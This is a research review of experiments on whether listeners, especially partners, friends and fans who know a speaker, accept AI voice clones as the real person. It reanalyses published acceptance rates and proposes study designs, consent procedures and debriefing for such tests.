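| Voice | Hesitation sounds | Unaltered sentences | Smaller alteration | Larger alteration |
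| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | 91% | 99% | 87% | 62% |
| Stranger learned in the experiment | 64% | 71% | 56% | 48% |
| New speaker | 47% | 45% | 51% | 53% |

A control group learned the partners' voices and the other stranger's voice from scratch. They recognized the two about equally well from hesitation sounds (63% and 65%), so the partners' voices weren't simply easier to recognize.

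Listeners almost never mistook anyone else for their partner, doing so for at most 4% of clips even with the larger alteration. Their errors came from rejecting their partner's real voice once it sounded wrong. Kanber and colleagues hadn't predicted this, because someone who knows the full range of a voice might equally accept more variation in it.

A clone that is a few semitones off in pitch would therefore probably fail to convince many listeners who know the speaker well, while strangers might not notice. But the experiment altered whole voices uniformly, whereas a clone may have the right pitch and the wrong rhythm. A partner might also more readily accept a fault that sounds like tiredness or a cold.

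The results also show why an experimenter can't create this kind of familiarity in the laboratory. Listeners did well on the learned voice during training, but much worse when they heard only an "um". Brain scans are consistent with this. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that brain responses to different clips of one speaker varied more when the listener knew that speaker personally, which suggests a more detailed memory of the voice.

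### How fans and friends respond to clones

In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), about half of the participants accepted clones of strangers or weren't sure about them. The share was about the same for speakers they had just heard for 30 seconds to two minutes, and fell to 20% for famous speakers. This is a large effect, but current models are much better than those of 2021, and their clones may contain fewer of the faults that helped participants detect the clones of famous speakers.

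A newer experiment found almost no benefit from knowing the speaker. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) asked 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners to classify 80 clips as natural or artificial. Half were ElevenLabs clones, each made from one to two minutes of speech. Listeners were right 59% of the time. They also said whether they knew the voices in the clips from celebrity interviews. Knowing the voice made no significant difference to the Japanese listeners' accuracy. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) report the Spanish half of the data. On interviews with Spanish celebrities, accuracy was 76.7% for familiar voices and 73.9% for unfamiliar ones.

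The Spanish figures rest on at most 560 answers, so the margin of error on the difference is at least seven percentage points. The data are consistent with a benefit of ten points, but not with one of 30 points, as in *Hello, It's Me*. The measure of familiarity may also have hidden some of the benefit. After hearing each clip, listeners said whether they knew the voice, so someone who knew the celebrity but heard a poor clone might have said "no", and their answer would have been counted as one about an unfamiliar voice.

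This was also a test of whether speech was real, in which anyone can use cues such as missing breaths. Knowing the speaker should matter more when listeners have to identify who is speaking. One listener did use knowledge that a stranger would not have had, correctly judging a clip artificial because "Rosario doesn't pronounce her /s/ that much when she speaks".

*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025) compared friends and strangers more directly. The researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Then 47 of these people rated real and cloned clips of themselves and their friend for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

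People who knew the speaker rated clones about the same as the real recordings or lower for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The paper suggests that cloning moves accents and speaking styles towards a norm that strangers like. People who knew the speaker generally preferred their friend's voice to their own. They also rated a clone of either voice higher on all four traits when they thought it sounded more like the original.

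These ratings show that the same change can make a clone more appealing to strangers but less appealing to friends. A developer who tuned a model on strangers' ratings could therefore make its voices more pleasant and its impersonations worse without noticing. The ratings don't measure how many friends would have mistaken a clone for the real person.

*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) reports a hint of the same pattern. Sixty-five followers of two social media creators watched an animated character speak once with a clone of the creator's voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. In written comments, viewers often said they recognized the creator but noted differences from the real voice. Five comments described the stranger's clone as comparatively natural or pleasant, and one described the creator's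 that way. These numbers are tiny, but both voices were clones, so the creator's wasn't at a disadvantage just because it was synthetic.

### The cloned professor

Researchers often cite one experiment as evidence that even listeners who know the speaker are easy to fool. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, cloned the voice of a professor at their university from about three hours of recordings. They then asked 102 people to judge ten real clips and eleven clones. On average, listeners detected the clones 37% of the time. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, repeat this number and describe the professor as "familiar to their participants".

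About a third of them didn't know his voice, and the average hides large differences between groups:

| Listeners | Number | Knew his voice | Score on clones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | Yes | 55% |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | Yes | 63% |
| Colleagues | 17 | Yes | 27% |
| Others | 52 | About a third | 27% |

The scores are also hard to compare with a coin toss, as the paper does, because guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%. Listeners could answer "real", "rather real", "rather fake", "fake" or "no idea". Barnekow et al. dropped the "no idea" answers and gave the two "rather" answers half weight. If a correct "rather fake" earned half a point, someone choosing at random among the other four answers would score 37.5% on the clones, almost exactly the reported average. Someone guessing only between the two "rather" answers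 would score 25%. The 27% scored by the professor's colleagues could therefore come from cautious guessing, and doesn't show that the clones sounded more real to them than the professor did.

The students' higher scores suggest that knowing the speaker helped, but Barnekow and colleagues offer other explanations. The students were younger, worked with computers and may have been more motivated. Some listeners may also have ignored the request to play each clip only once, which would have allowed them to compare clips. This was another realness task, so the scores don't measure how much the clones sounded like him.

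### One's own voice

People are easy to recruit as judges of their own cloned voices, since each target speaker is also a potential listener. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) recorded 21 people reading for about ten seconds and cloned their voices. Participants watched a video to disrupt their memory of the recording, then rated on a seven-point scale how much each clip sounded like their own voice.

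Their own recordings averaged 6.7 and their clones 4.4, while clones of another person of similar age and the same gender averaged about 1.5. These ratings give the clones a baseline-corrected acceptance score of a little over 0.5. The researchers also blended each person's clone with the other person's in steps of 1%. The average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale when the blend contained 35% of the other voice.

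The score of 0.5 may understate how well the cloning system can imitate a voice. Participants' "own voice" clips came from the recording they had just made, so they may have recognized the recording as well as the voice. Each participant also heard the pure clone only once. Software that estimates audio quality rated those clones about 2.1 out of 5, compared with more than 3 for the clones of the other person.

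Even a better experiment of this kind would provide little evidence about how friends and relatives judge a voice. People hear their own speech partly through the bones of the skull, so a real recording of themselves sounds slightly wrong to them. They can also fail to notice their own clone, as most participants did in the robot experiment described earlier.

### Knowledge and expectation

Listeners who know a voice have better sensitivity to clones of it, because they can hear faults that a stranger would miss. But expecting to hear the voice can make them more likely to accept a clone, because expectation changes their response bias. Someone who sees her sister's name on the phone and hears "it's me" needs less evidence from the voice than someone who has to identify an unknown speaker, and she may need even less if she fears for her sister's safety.

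Kuch and colleagues cite the scam-call study *You Creep! It Really Worked!* as evidence that familiar voices can persuade people in emotionally charged situations despite technical flaws. Their own experiment gives less support to the idea that a familiar voice automatically brings trust. The gap between followers' trust in the creator and their trust in the animated character was no smaller when the character spoke with the creator's voice than when it spoke with a stranger's. But the character had a stiff, artificial face, and nobody had reason to believe that the creator was really speaking.

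An experimenter can separate the two effects by varying what listeners expect. Half of the relatives hear a clip and say who is speaking. The other half first read that they will hear a voice message from the target speaker. Both halves need real recordings, clones and foils. Suppose the expectation lowers listeners' cutoff by one standard deviation and changes nothing else. The results might look like this (the neutral acceptance rates are invented):

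| | Real voice | Clone | Foil | Baseline-corrected acceptance | Clone's d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 95% | 40% | 2% | 0.41 | 1.80 |
| Told to expect the speaker | 99.6% | 77.2% | 14.6% | 0.74 | 1.80 |

Bias has a large effect on baseline-corrected acceptance here, though it had only a small one in the earlier example with strangers. Relatives already accept the real voice almost every time, so a lower cutoff can hardly raise that rate, but it can raise the clone's rate substantially. Comparing the two scores alone would suggest that the clone had become much better, although the audio is identical. d′ is 1.80 in both conditions, so listeners can tell the clone from a foil equally well in each. The rise in acceptance from 40% to 77% still matters because it shows how much more often the same clone would succeed with someone who expects the call.

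### Choosing groups of listeners

A test should include listeners with different degrees of familiarity:

| Group | How they know the voice | Whom to recruit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers | From one recording in the experiment | People who have never heard the speaker |
| Audience of a public figure | From broadcasts, podcasts or videos | Regular listeners or viewers |
| Colleagues | From meetings and calls | People who have worked with the speaker for at least six months |
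| Close relations | From daily life | Partners, family and close friends |

Strangers, colleagues and close relations should judge the same target speakers, using the same clips. Otherwise the groups might differ only because one set of voices was easier to clone. Public figures need their own group of strangers, such as people in another country who have never heard them. The experimenter should also record how long listeners have known the speaker and how often they talk by phone, since these vary a lot within each group. In Kanber and colleagues' experiment, the couples had been together for between six months and 17 years.

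Close relations are scarce, but a test may need fewer of them than of other listeners. If they accept the real voice 95% of the time and the clone 80%, about 75 listeners per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three lineups, one per condition, would then need 225 listeners, which could be five relations for each of 45 target speakers.

Recruiting whole groups of friends or coworkers makes this easier, because everyone can be both a speaker and a listener. Ten colleagues who all know each other provide 90 listener-speaker pairs. Results from these pairs aren't independent, so the analysis still needs terms for speakers and listeners, as in the mixed-effects model described earlier.

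### Checking familiarity without refreshing it

Some people overestimate how well they know a public figure. In the followers' experiment, reported in *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026), 14 of the 105 people who said they knew the creator failed a knowledge check. The check required both the creator's real name and artist name. Participants also had to have watched or heard the creator in the previous three months. Someone could meet both requirements and still not recognize the voice.

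To check directly whether listeners know the target speaker's voice, the experimenter can play a real recording of it among a few foils and ask who, if anyone, they recognize. This check should come after the main test, because hearing the real voice beforehand would refresh listeners' memory. It must also use a different recording from the one in the real-voice condition, because excluding everyone who failed to recognize that same clip would make the acceptance rate for the real voice 100% by construction. The experimenter must apply the same exclusion rule in every condition and should fix it before looking at any answers about clones.

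Listeners who know the speaker should get no exposure audio. If a woman hears a recording of her brother and then a clone, she can compare the two clips as a stranger would, and the test no longer measures her memory of his voice. Kanber and colleagues played listeners their partner's voice before the main tasks, which may have helped the listeners a little. Tang and Groh's trials with familiar public figures also start with a real recording. Strangers need exposure audio, so the experimenter should score each group separately, using that group's own results for real voices and foils.

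A relative may reject a perfect clone because of its wording, for example if it says "Hello, mother" when the real person always says "Mum". The real recordings and the clones should therefore cover equally ordinary subjects, without nicknames or private details. A few clips could add such details later to measure how much they affect listeners' judgments.

### Consent and debriefing

The target speaker has to agree to the cloning itself. The consent form should say what the clone will say, who will hear it, and when the researchers will delete the clone and the speaker embedding. The speaker should also be able to approve the sentences and withdraw at any point before publication. Kuch and colleagues used voices with their owners' permission or from material authorized for the study, and argue that people should be able to track, change and revoke their consent. The need for consent means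 researchers can't clone a celebrity just because recordings are easy to find, but they can instead use a podcaster or local politician who agrees to take part.

Expecting clones could change what listeners listen for, so the experimenter has to withhold some information until afterwards. Shimizu and colleagues described the voices as "manipulated" in their consent form, without mentioning cloning, and explained the experiment in an interview afterwards. A form for relatives could say that they will hear familiar and unfamiliar voices, that software has changed some of the recordings, and that they will learn the full purpose at the end. Speakers must also keep the cloning secret until their relatives have finished. This is impossible in a group where everyone is both speaker and listener and knows about the cloning. The experimenter then has to tell them all that clones will be present and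 accept that they will be more suspicious.

The experiment should include only people who have signed up for it, and should never use surprise calls. It also shouldn't simulate an accident, an arrest or a request for money. An ordinary message about a late train is enough to test whether someone accepts the voice, and it won't make a mother think her son is in hospital.

The experimenter should debrief listeners immediately afterward by telling them which clips were clones, playing those clips again next to real recordings, and explaining that the speaker never said the cloned words. Listeners can then decide whether the researchers may keep their answers. Shimizu and colleagues report that their participants were uncomfortable having their voices manipulated, so speakers need a debriefing too, especially if a close relative failed to notice the clone. Families may also want to agree on a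 code word for future calls, a precaution that Kuch and colleagues mention.

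## Why two large studies of cloned identity report 80% and 59%

Two large experiments measured how often listeners take a voice clone for the real person. Barrington and colleagues found about 80%, while Tang and Groh, who tested another company's clones, found 59%. This difference alone doesn't show that the first company's clones are much better.

But listeners in the first experiment also recognized real voices as the same person much more often. They answered "same" for 92% of pairs of real clips from one speaker, while Tang and Groh's listeners did so for 69% of pairs of different real recordings of one speaker. Even a perfect clone would therefore have scored about 92% in the first experiment and 69% in Tang and Groh's.

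The 80% figure often appears without this baseline. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on voices as evidence of identity, cites it with no figure for real voices. It also says that "the same listeners" recognized AI-generated recordings only about 60% of the time, but a separate group did that task.

### The experiment behind the 80%

The speakers were 220 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each speaker answered 32 prompts on a webcam in one online survey (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2024, *DeepSpeak Dataset v1.0*). ElevenLabs' software cloned each voice from about a minute of speech, recorded in response to the first two prompts, a list of ten sentences and a short paragraph. The clone then spoke the words of the person's other responses. The recordings used to make a clone and the real clips that listeners compared the clone with therefore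 came from the same survey, and presumably from the same microphone and room.

Each of the 304 listeners in the identity task heard one of ten batches, which contained 40 pairs of clips and four attention checks. Of the 400 pairs, 88 combined a real clip with a clone of the same speaker, so each listener judged about nine of these. Three quarters of the pairs consisted of single sentences read aloud. The instructions, which Barrington and colleagues reproduce in a later preprint, told listeners to "focus only on the identity of the person talking" and to ignore the manner and content of the speech.

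Some pairs contained two clips of the same clone. Listeners answered "same" for 93.7% of these, about as often as for two real clips of one person. So the clones were consistent from one sentence to the next. When listeners rejected a clone, they were probably responding to a steady difference from the target, either in the voice itself or in the sound quality. (There were only 27 such pairs, so a small difference from real voices could have gone unnoticed.)

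The 80% is rounded from an average of 79.8%, which Barrington and colleagues report in the first preprint. The published article still gives 80% in its abstract, but its results section reports medians, and the median listener accepted 83% of the clones.

### The experiment behind the 59%

Tang and Groh took their recordings from online interviews and podcasts with 100 public figures. The speakers were divided equally among New York City, Southern, African American, Latino and Asian American English. Each speaker had one reference recording, which listeners compared with 98 others:

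| Comparison recording | Number per speaker | "Same" answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another part of the reference recording | 1 | 90.5% |
| A different real recording of the speaker | 4 | 69.1% |
| A clone of the speaker | 4 | 59.3% |
| A real recording of someone else | 4 | 25.8% |
| A clone of someone else | 4 | 27.4% |
| A morph | 81 | 38% |

A morph blends the cloned voices of two people in set proportions. Cartesia's Sonic 3 software produced both the morphs and the clones. It made each clone from one of the speaker's four other real recordings. Each clone spoke a random sentence from a podcast transcript.

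Listeners never compared a clone with the recording it came from. This made the task harder than in the other experiment, where all of a speaker's audio came from one survey.

### Correcting for the baselines

Baseline-corrected acceptance puts each clone on a scale from the foil rate (0) to the rate for real voices (1):

| | Barrington and colleagues, medians | Barrington and colleagues, means | Tang and Groh, means |
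| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real voice | 100% | 92.0% | 69.1% |
| Clone | 83.3% | 79.8% | 59.3% |
| Foil | 11.1% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Baseline-corrected acceptance | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The published results give scores of 0.81 and 0.77, but the first uses medians and the second uses means. More than half of Barrington's listeners accepted every real pair, so the median is 100% and doesn't reflect how often the others made mistakes. Using means for both gives 0.84 and 0.77, which reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

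The pairs varied enough that the 95% interval for the remaining difference is roughly −0.01 to 0.15, so ElevenLabs' clones may have been no better than Cartesia's, or noticeably better.

The scores could also be close by coincidence. One system might make better clones but face a harder test, and the two effects could cancel out. How close the scores are also depends on the scale. Estimated from the group averages, d′ is 2.47 for real voices and 1.90 for clones in the first experiment, and 1.15 and 0.88 in the second. The clones keep 77% of the real voices' d′ in both experiments. But the difference in d′ between real voices and clones is 0.57 in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second, so by that measure Cartesia's clones were closer to the real voices.

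### How much a shared recording helps

The baselines differ because Tang and Groh also paired clips from different recordings. Their listeners accepted 90.5% of real pairs from a single recording but only 69.1% of those from different recordings. The first figure is close to the 92.0% for Barrington's real pairs, which came from a single survey, so Tang and Groh's listeners were probably not careless or unusually reluctant to answer "same".

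Other research suggests that the 59% figure is not unusual. In *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, listeners who didn't know the speakers correctly matched only 57% of same-speaker pairs, even though the speech wasn't highly expressive. A perfect clone would score about 57% under those conditions, slightly less than Cartesia's imperfect clones scored in Tang and Groh's study.

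We can estimate Barrington's results if the clips had come from different recordings. The fall from 90.5% to 69.1% is 0.81 standard deviations on the z scale used to calculate d′. Subtracting the same amount on that scale from Barrington's averages would lower acceptance of real voices from 92% to 72%, and of clones from 80% to 51%. The shared session is therefore enough to explain the whole gap between 80% and 59%, and without it ElevenLabs' clones would be accepted less often than Cartesia's.

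This calculation assumes that a shared session helps a clone as much as it helps a real voice. A clone can copy the sound of a room or a speaker's mood that day, but perhaps only partly. If a clone gets half the benefit, acceptance of Barrington's clones would fall to 67% instead of 51%, and ElevenLabs would be ahead again. Neither experiment measured how much a clone benefits.

Two parts of one interview may also be more alike than two answers to a survey, because the speaker is still in the same conversation. The true session effect in Barrington's experiment could therefore be smaller than 0.81.

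### Other differences between the experiments

The studies used different cloning systems and gave them different amounts of audio. ElevenLabs received about a minute, and Cartesia received 12 seconds. Either difference could have made ElevenLabs' clones better. Tang and Groh ran a follow-up with a second system, CosyVoice 2, on ten new speakers. They report how well software predicted the listeners' answers but not how often listeners accepted the clones, so the published results don't help separate the effect of the system from the effects of other differences between the studies.

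Speaking style may also have lowered acceptance of Tang and Groh's clones. *Speaker Discrimination in Humans and Machines* (Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan, 2020) found that listeners were better at telling whether two clips had the same speaker when both were read aloud or both were conversational. Barrington and colleagues matched their clips for style. Tang and Groh's real recordings were all conversational, but their clones spoke isolated sentences from other people's podcasts, so the clones may have sounded less like the reference. Baseline correction can't remove the effect of a mismatch that is present only in the clones.

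Clip length is unlikely to explain the gap. Tang and Groh's clips were longer, and Barrington's regression linked longer clips to more "same" answers, so any effect of length should have narrowed the gap.

#### The foils

Listeners accepted only 14% of Barrington's foils, which software chose for their similarity, compared with 26% of Tang and Groh's, which were matched by demographics. This is surprising, because foils chosen for similarity might be expected to confuse listeners more.

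Recording conditions may explain the gap. Barrington's speakers each used their own webcam, so a change of room or microphone between two real clips nearly always meant a change of speaker. In Tang and Groh's experiment, such a change was a much weaker clue, because different recordings of the same person also had different backgrounds. Barrington's listeners mentioned background noise as a clue 79 times across the identity and realness tasks. Average noise levels had no significant effect on their performance, but that doesn't show whether listeners noticed when the noise in two clips matched.

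Accent may also explain the difference. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites experiments with cloned voices in which accent differences affected identity judgements. Tang and Groh's foils shared the target's dialect group, so listeners were less able to rule them out by accent.

The difference in how often listeners accepted foils has little effect on the corrected scores. If Barrington's listeners had also accepted 26% of foils, the score based on means would have fallen only from 0.84 to 0.82.

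#### What listeners knew about AI

The listeners in Barrington's identity test didn't know that some voices were synthetic, but Tang and Groh don't say whether theirs did. Groh also led a similar project at Northwestern University, *Mapping Computational Personality Rights via Audio Embeddings and Human Perception*, whose consent form warns that one clip in a pair may be AI-generated. But that project let people answer "I cannot decide", an option Tang and Groh didn't offer, so the form may be from a different experiment.

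A warning could have made listeners reject clones they would otherwise have accepted. But if they had become suspicious of anything that sounded synthetic, they should also have accepted fewer clones of other people than real recordings of other people, and they did not.

The mix of trials may also matter. About half of Barrington's pairs had a single identity, if a clone counts as the person it imitates. In Tang and Groh's experiment, 65% of judgements were about morphs, many of which fell between two people. Listeners who hear many near misses may become stricter, or may stop expecting a clear match. They accepted pairs from one recording at a high rate, which suggests that they didn't become much stricter overall. But those pairs were easy, and a stricter cutoff would have a larger effect on doubtful voices such as clones.

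#### Public figures and private speakers

Tang and Groh's speakers were public figures, so some listeners might have known their voices and noticed faults in the clones. To check, Tang and Groh asked listeners in every trial to name the first speaker by choosing one of four names or "I don't know". Listeners didn't give the right name in 78% of judgements.

The remaining 22% probably overstates how many listeners recognized the voice, since anyone guessing among four names would be right a quarter of the time. Some listeners may have known a voice they couldn't name, but the check still makes it hard to treat this as an experiment on familiar voices.

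Familiarity could still have lowered the average a little. If listeners who named the speaker accepted clones 25 percentage points less often than those who didn't, their 22% of the judgements would lower overall acceptance by between five and six points, about a quarter of the gap between the experiments.

Tang and Groh's speakers were also public figures, who are used to being recorded and whose delivery may vary more between interviews than a private person's does within one survey. Tang and Groh represented five dialect groups equally, while Barrington's speakers were mostly white Americans not chosen by dialect. If cloning software handles some dialects worse than others, this would lower the average for Tang and Groh's clones. They had no private speakers for comparison, so their data can't show how much these differences matter.

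### Clones that most listeners rejected

Individual clones vary widely around both averages. For 26% of Tang and Groh's 400 clone pairs, most listeners judged the two voices to be different people, and for another 16% the vote was tied. Some of these results are due to chance, but if the acceptance rates are roughly normally distributed, an unlimited number of listeners would probably reject between 24% and 30% of the clones by majority vote.

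The majority also rejected 17% of the pairs that contained two different real recordings of the same speaker. Some of the clones' failures therefore reflect the difficulty of matching any two recordings of a person, not a fault in the cloning.

Acceptance rates varied about as much across Barrington's clones as across Tang and Groh's. The standard deviation across Barrington's clone pairs was 16.5 percentage points, or about 15 after allowing for chance, which is within the range of 13 to 18 estimated earlier for Tang and Groh's. For real pairs in Barrington's experiment, it was only 8 points. So neither 80% nor 59% is a good prediction for a particular person's clone, even under the same test conditions.

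### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could record the same speakers on two days and clone the first day's recordings with both ElevenLabs and Cartesia. Listeners would compare each clone, and another real clip from the first day, with reference recordings from both days. If the gap arises because the cloned recording and the reference came from the same session, acceptance should fall sharply for both systems when the reference comes from the second day. ElevenLabs should stay well ahead with either day's reference if the gap is due to the systems themselves.

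A cheaper option is to add 100 clones to Tang and Groh's experiment, each made from one part of a reference recording and compared with another part of the same recording. Acceptance should stay near 59% if sharing a recording has no effect for clones, and rise to about 85% if it helps them as much as it helps real voices. With ten listeners per pair, the margin of error would be around five percentage points, small enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

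## Confounds in studies that ask whether a voice is real

Listeners judged identity in the two experiments in the previous section, but in most listening studies of deepfakes they judge whether a voice is real. People often use these studies as evidence about impersonation, which the studies don't measure. The studies also have confounds, which are differences other than the one under study that can change the result. Several of these confounds can also distort the results of a lineup.

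### Realness results as evidence of impersonation

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) begins with a Hong Kong bank manager who transferred $400,000 after a call that used a cloned voice of a company director he had spoken to before. The experiment tests whether strangers can tell that a recording of a woman's voice reading aloud is synthetic. Nobody had to recognize her voice, so the results don't show whether the manager should have noticed that the caller's voice wasn't the director's.

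*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a paper on phone scams, cites this study and similar ones as evidence that people are bad at detecting audio deepfakes. It notes that most of these studies use short, neutral sentences, without the urgency or claims of authority that a scammer would add. Adding these would make the tests more realistic, but listeners would still be judging only whether a voice is real. Barrington and colleagues also noted this limitation when they reviewed three earlier studies of voice clones, none of which had asked listeners who was speaking.

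A synthetic voice can pass a realness test without resembling any particular person. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested 40 voices that ElevenLabs' software had generated to fit a given gender, age and accent, with no target speaker. Listeners called these voices human 41% of the time. Clones that resemble their targets can also fail a realness test. Barrington and colleagues' listeners usually accepted a clone as its target, while a separate group recognized 61% of the clones as AI-generated.

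### Did listeners become more sceptical?

The largest study of realness, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game that anyone can play. Its 1,768 players heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or fake, making 35,532 judgements in total. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Since a 2021 version of the game, which had 472 players and 13 systems, accuracy on fakes had barely changed, but accuracy on real clips had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing signs of synthesis but increasingly distrust authentic speech.

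If listeners had only become more suspicious, though, they should also have caught more fakes. We can check this by calculating sensitivity and response bias separately. The usual measure of bias is the criterion, c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here a hit is a fake that listeners call fake, and a false alarm is a real clip that they call fake. A c of 0 means no leaning either way, and a negative c means a leaning towards "fake". The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if only one of the two had changed:

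| | Correct on fakes | Correct on real clips | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 game | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 game | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Only bias changes | 80.3% | 64.1% | 1.21 | −0.25 |
| Only sensitivity changes | 67.8% | 67.6% | 0.92 | 0.00 |

More suspicion alone would have raised accuracy on fakes to 80%. It stayed at 71%, so players in 2026 were also worse at telling the two kinds of clip apart. Lower sensitivity accounts for about five of the 8.6 points lost on real clips, and the leaning towards "fake" accounts for the rest. (These are rough estimates from pooled answers.)

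*What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an experiment with audiovisual deepfakes, found a similar pattern and reported both measures. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did worse than hearing participants mainly because they called more authentic clips fake. Their d′ was lower (1.47 against 2.35), and they were biased towards answering "fake" (c = −0.20). If the study had measured only accuracy on real clips, the groups would have appeared to differ in trust.

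#### Which fakes the players heard

Müller and Choong point out that the nearly constant accuracy on fakes hides large differences between systems. Players caught 65.4% of fakes from commercial services and from systems that generate speech with a language model, but 74.9% of fakes from older types of system. A different mix of systems would have given a different average, even with the same players.

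The game also played hard fakes more often. It weighted each system by how often players had failed to catch it, so a system they caught 90% of the time came up about a quarter as often as one they caught 60% of the time. The 2021 game used the same method, but the 2026 version had ten times as many systems and so more hard ones to choose from. Neither game's average measures how well people would do with a random sample of fakes.

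The game was supposed to play real and fake clips equally often, but the published figures imply that about 65% of the judgements were about fakes. Accuracies of 71.2% on fakes and 64.1% on real clips would average 67.7% if the numbers were equal, but the reported overall accuracy is 68.7%. The counts for the commercial and language-model systems also give about 65%.

Because players learned the right answer after every round, they could have noticed that most clips were fake. With a d′ of 0.92 and 65% fakes, the best strategy would be to lean towards "fake" with a c of about −0.67. The players' actual c was −0.10, a much smaller lean that could come from playing the game rather than from a wider loss of trust in recordings.

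#### Who played

People who choose to play a game about spotting fakes may be unusually suspicious or skilled. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds. Practice may have helped, or the better players may have been less likely to quit. Only 136 of the 1,768 players were still playing by round 50.

A fairer comparison over time would recruit both groups the same way, play them the same clips in equal proportions, and give no feedback. Clips from new systems could go in a separate set, with d′ and c reported for each. A lineup with one decision per person avoids practice and feedback effects, but its results can still mislead if the experimenter pools several models into one pick rate or recruits listeners through an advertisement about deepfakes.

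### How fakes change judgements of real voices

Better fakes can make real voices seem less human. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners on the same day in October 2024. One group also heard the 40 invented voices, and the other heard clones of the 40 human speakers. A third group of 50 heard all 120 voices six days later.

| Voices in the experiment | Human voices called human | Clones called human | Invented voices called human |
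| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human and invented | 81% | – | 41% |
| Human and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners called the human voices human 19 percentage points less often when the other voices were clones than when the others were invented. That drop is more than twice the one between Müller and Choong's 2021 and 2026 games, and a loss of trust in recordings can't explain it, because the listeners heard both sets within a day. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made listeners second-guess themselves, while the less convincing invented voices made the human ones stand out. The same thing could have happened in the 2026 game, which had better fakes than the 2021 game.

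For this reason, an experimenter shouldn't compare a clone's 58% in one study with a real voice's 81% in another. Both scores have to come from the same session. To compare sessions, an experimenter can include the same few clips in each, some human and some obviously synthetic, and check whether judgements of them have shifted.

A single lineup with one clone among real foils is less vulnerable, because eight of the nine voices are human whichever model is being tested. The problem returns if each listener does several lineups or if the foils are cloned too.

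### Removing breaths and flawed clips

In the experiment with human voices and clones, listeners' average d′ was only 0.10, which was not reliably above zero. When all three kinds of voice were present, it was 0.13 for clones, which was reliable but still tiny. (The paper gives a d′ of 2.93 for the invented voices in that experiment. This doesn't fit the rates in the table, which imply about 0.9, but it doesn't affect the result for clones.)

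Lavan and colleagues conclude that voice clones can sound as real as human voices. But they chose human recordings without reading mistakes, regenerated any clone that had an audible glitch over the speech, and removed background noise, breaths and other noises from every clip. The listeners therefore compared selected clones with human speech that lacked some of the sounds that help identify it as human.

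Breathing, inflection and background noise were among the cues that listeners mentioned most in Barrington and colleagues' realness task. Barrington and colleagues also used ElevenLabs, but don't describe removing breaths or replacing flawed clones. Their listeners judged 39% of clones and 67% of real voices to be real, compared with 58% and 62% in Lavan and colleagues' experiment. We can't attribute all of the difference in the rates for clones to cleaning, because Lavan and colleagues used only read sentences, while some of Barrington and colleagues' clips were unscripted. Lavan and colleagues also cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, while Barrington and colleagues used each speaker's responses to two prompts.

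An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose the researchers replaced a quarter of the clones because they had glitches, and listeners would have called only 15% of those human. Without those replacements, listeners would have called 47% of the clones human instead of 58%, and d′ would have been about 0.4. If keeping the breaths had also raised the rate for human voices from 62% to 70%, d′ would have been about 0.6, close to the 0.7 in Barrington and colleagues' task.

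Lavan and colleagues defend the selection by saying that people trying to deceive others would also discard bad clips. This is reasonable for a recorded message but doesn't apply to a live call, where the caller can't listen to each sentence before sending it. The researchers also cleaned the human recordings, because processing only the AI voices would have biased the comparison. However, a scammer can't remove the breaths from the real voices people are used to hearing, so a test of deception should keep the breaths in the human recordings.

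Choosing the best clips can make a model seem better than it usually is, both in studies that ask whether a voice is real and in lineups, where the best of 20 clones may pass for the target when a typical one wouldn't. An experimenter can test both the first clip that a model produces and the best of, say, five, and report how many attempts each clone took. Heavy cleaning of the recordings could also remove clues to identity. Partners in Kanber and colleagues' experiment recognized each other from hesitation sounds alone 91% of the time, so cutting the "um"s could make the real voice harder to recognize and the clone look better by comparison.

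Gohsen and colleagues cleaned their clones more than the real recordings. They removed artifacts by hand and adjusted the balance of frequencies to match the real speech. Their results therefore reflect what a forger could achieve by patiently editing the model's output, not what the model produces by itself.

### One speaker per language

Mai and colleagues' experiment had 529 listeners but only two speakers, one woman reading in English and one in Mandarin. The fakes came from VITS, an older speech model trained on recordings of each woman. When listeners heard one clip at a time, they correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips.

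Adding listeners can't make up for having so few speakers. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say they chose one speaker per language so that listeners couldn't use outside cues.

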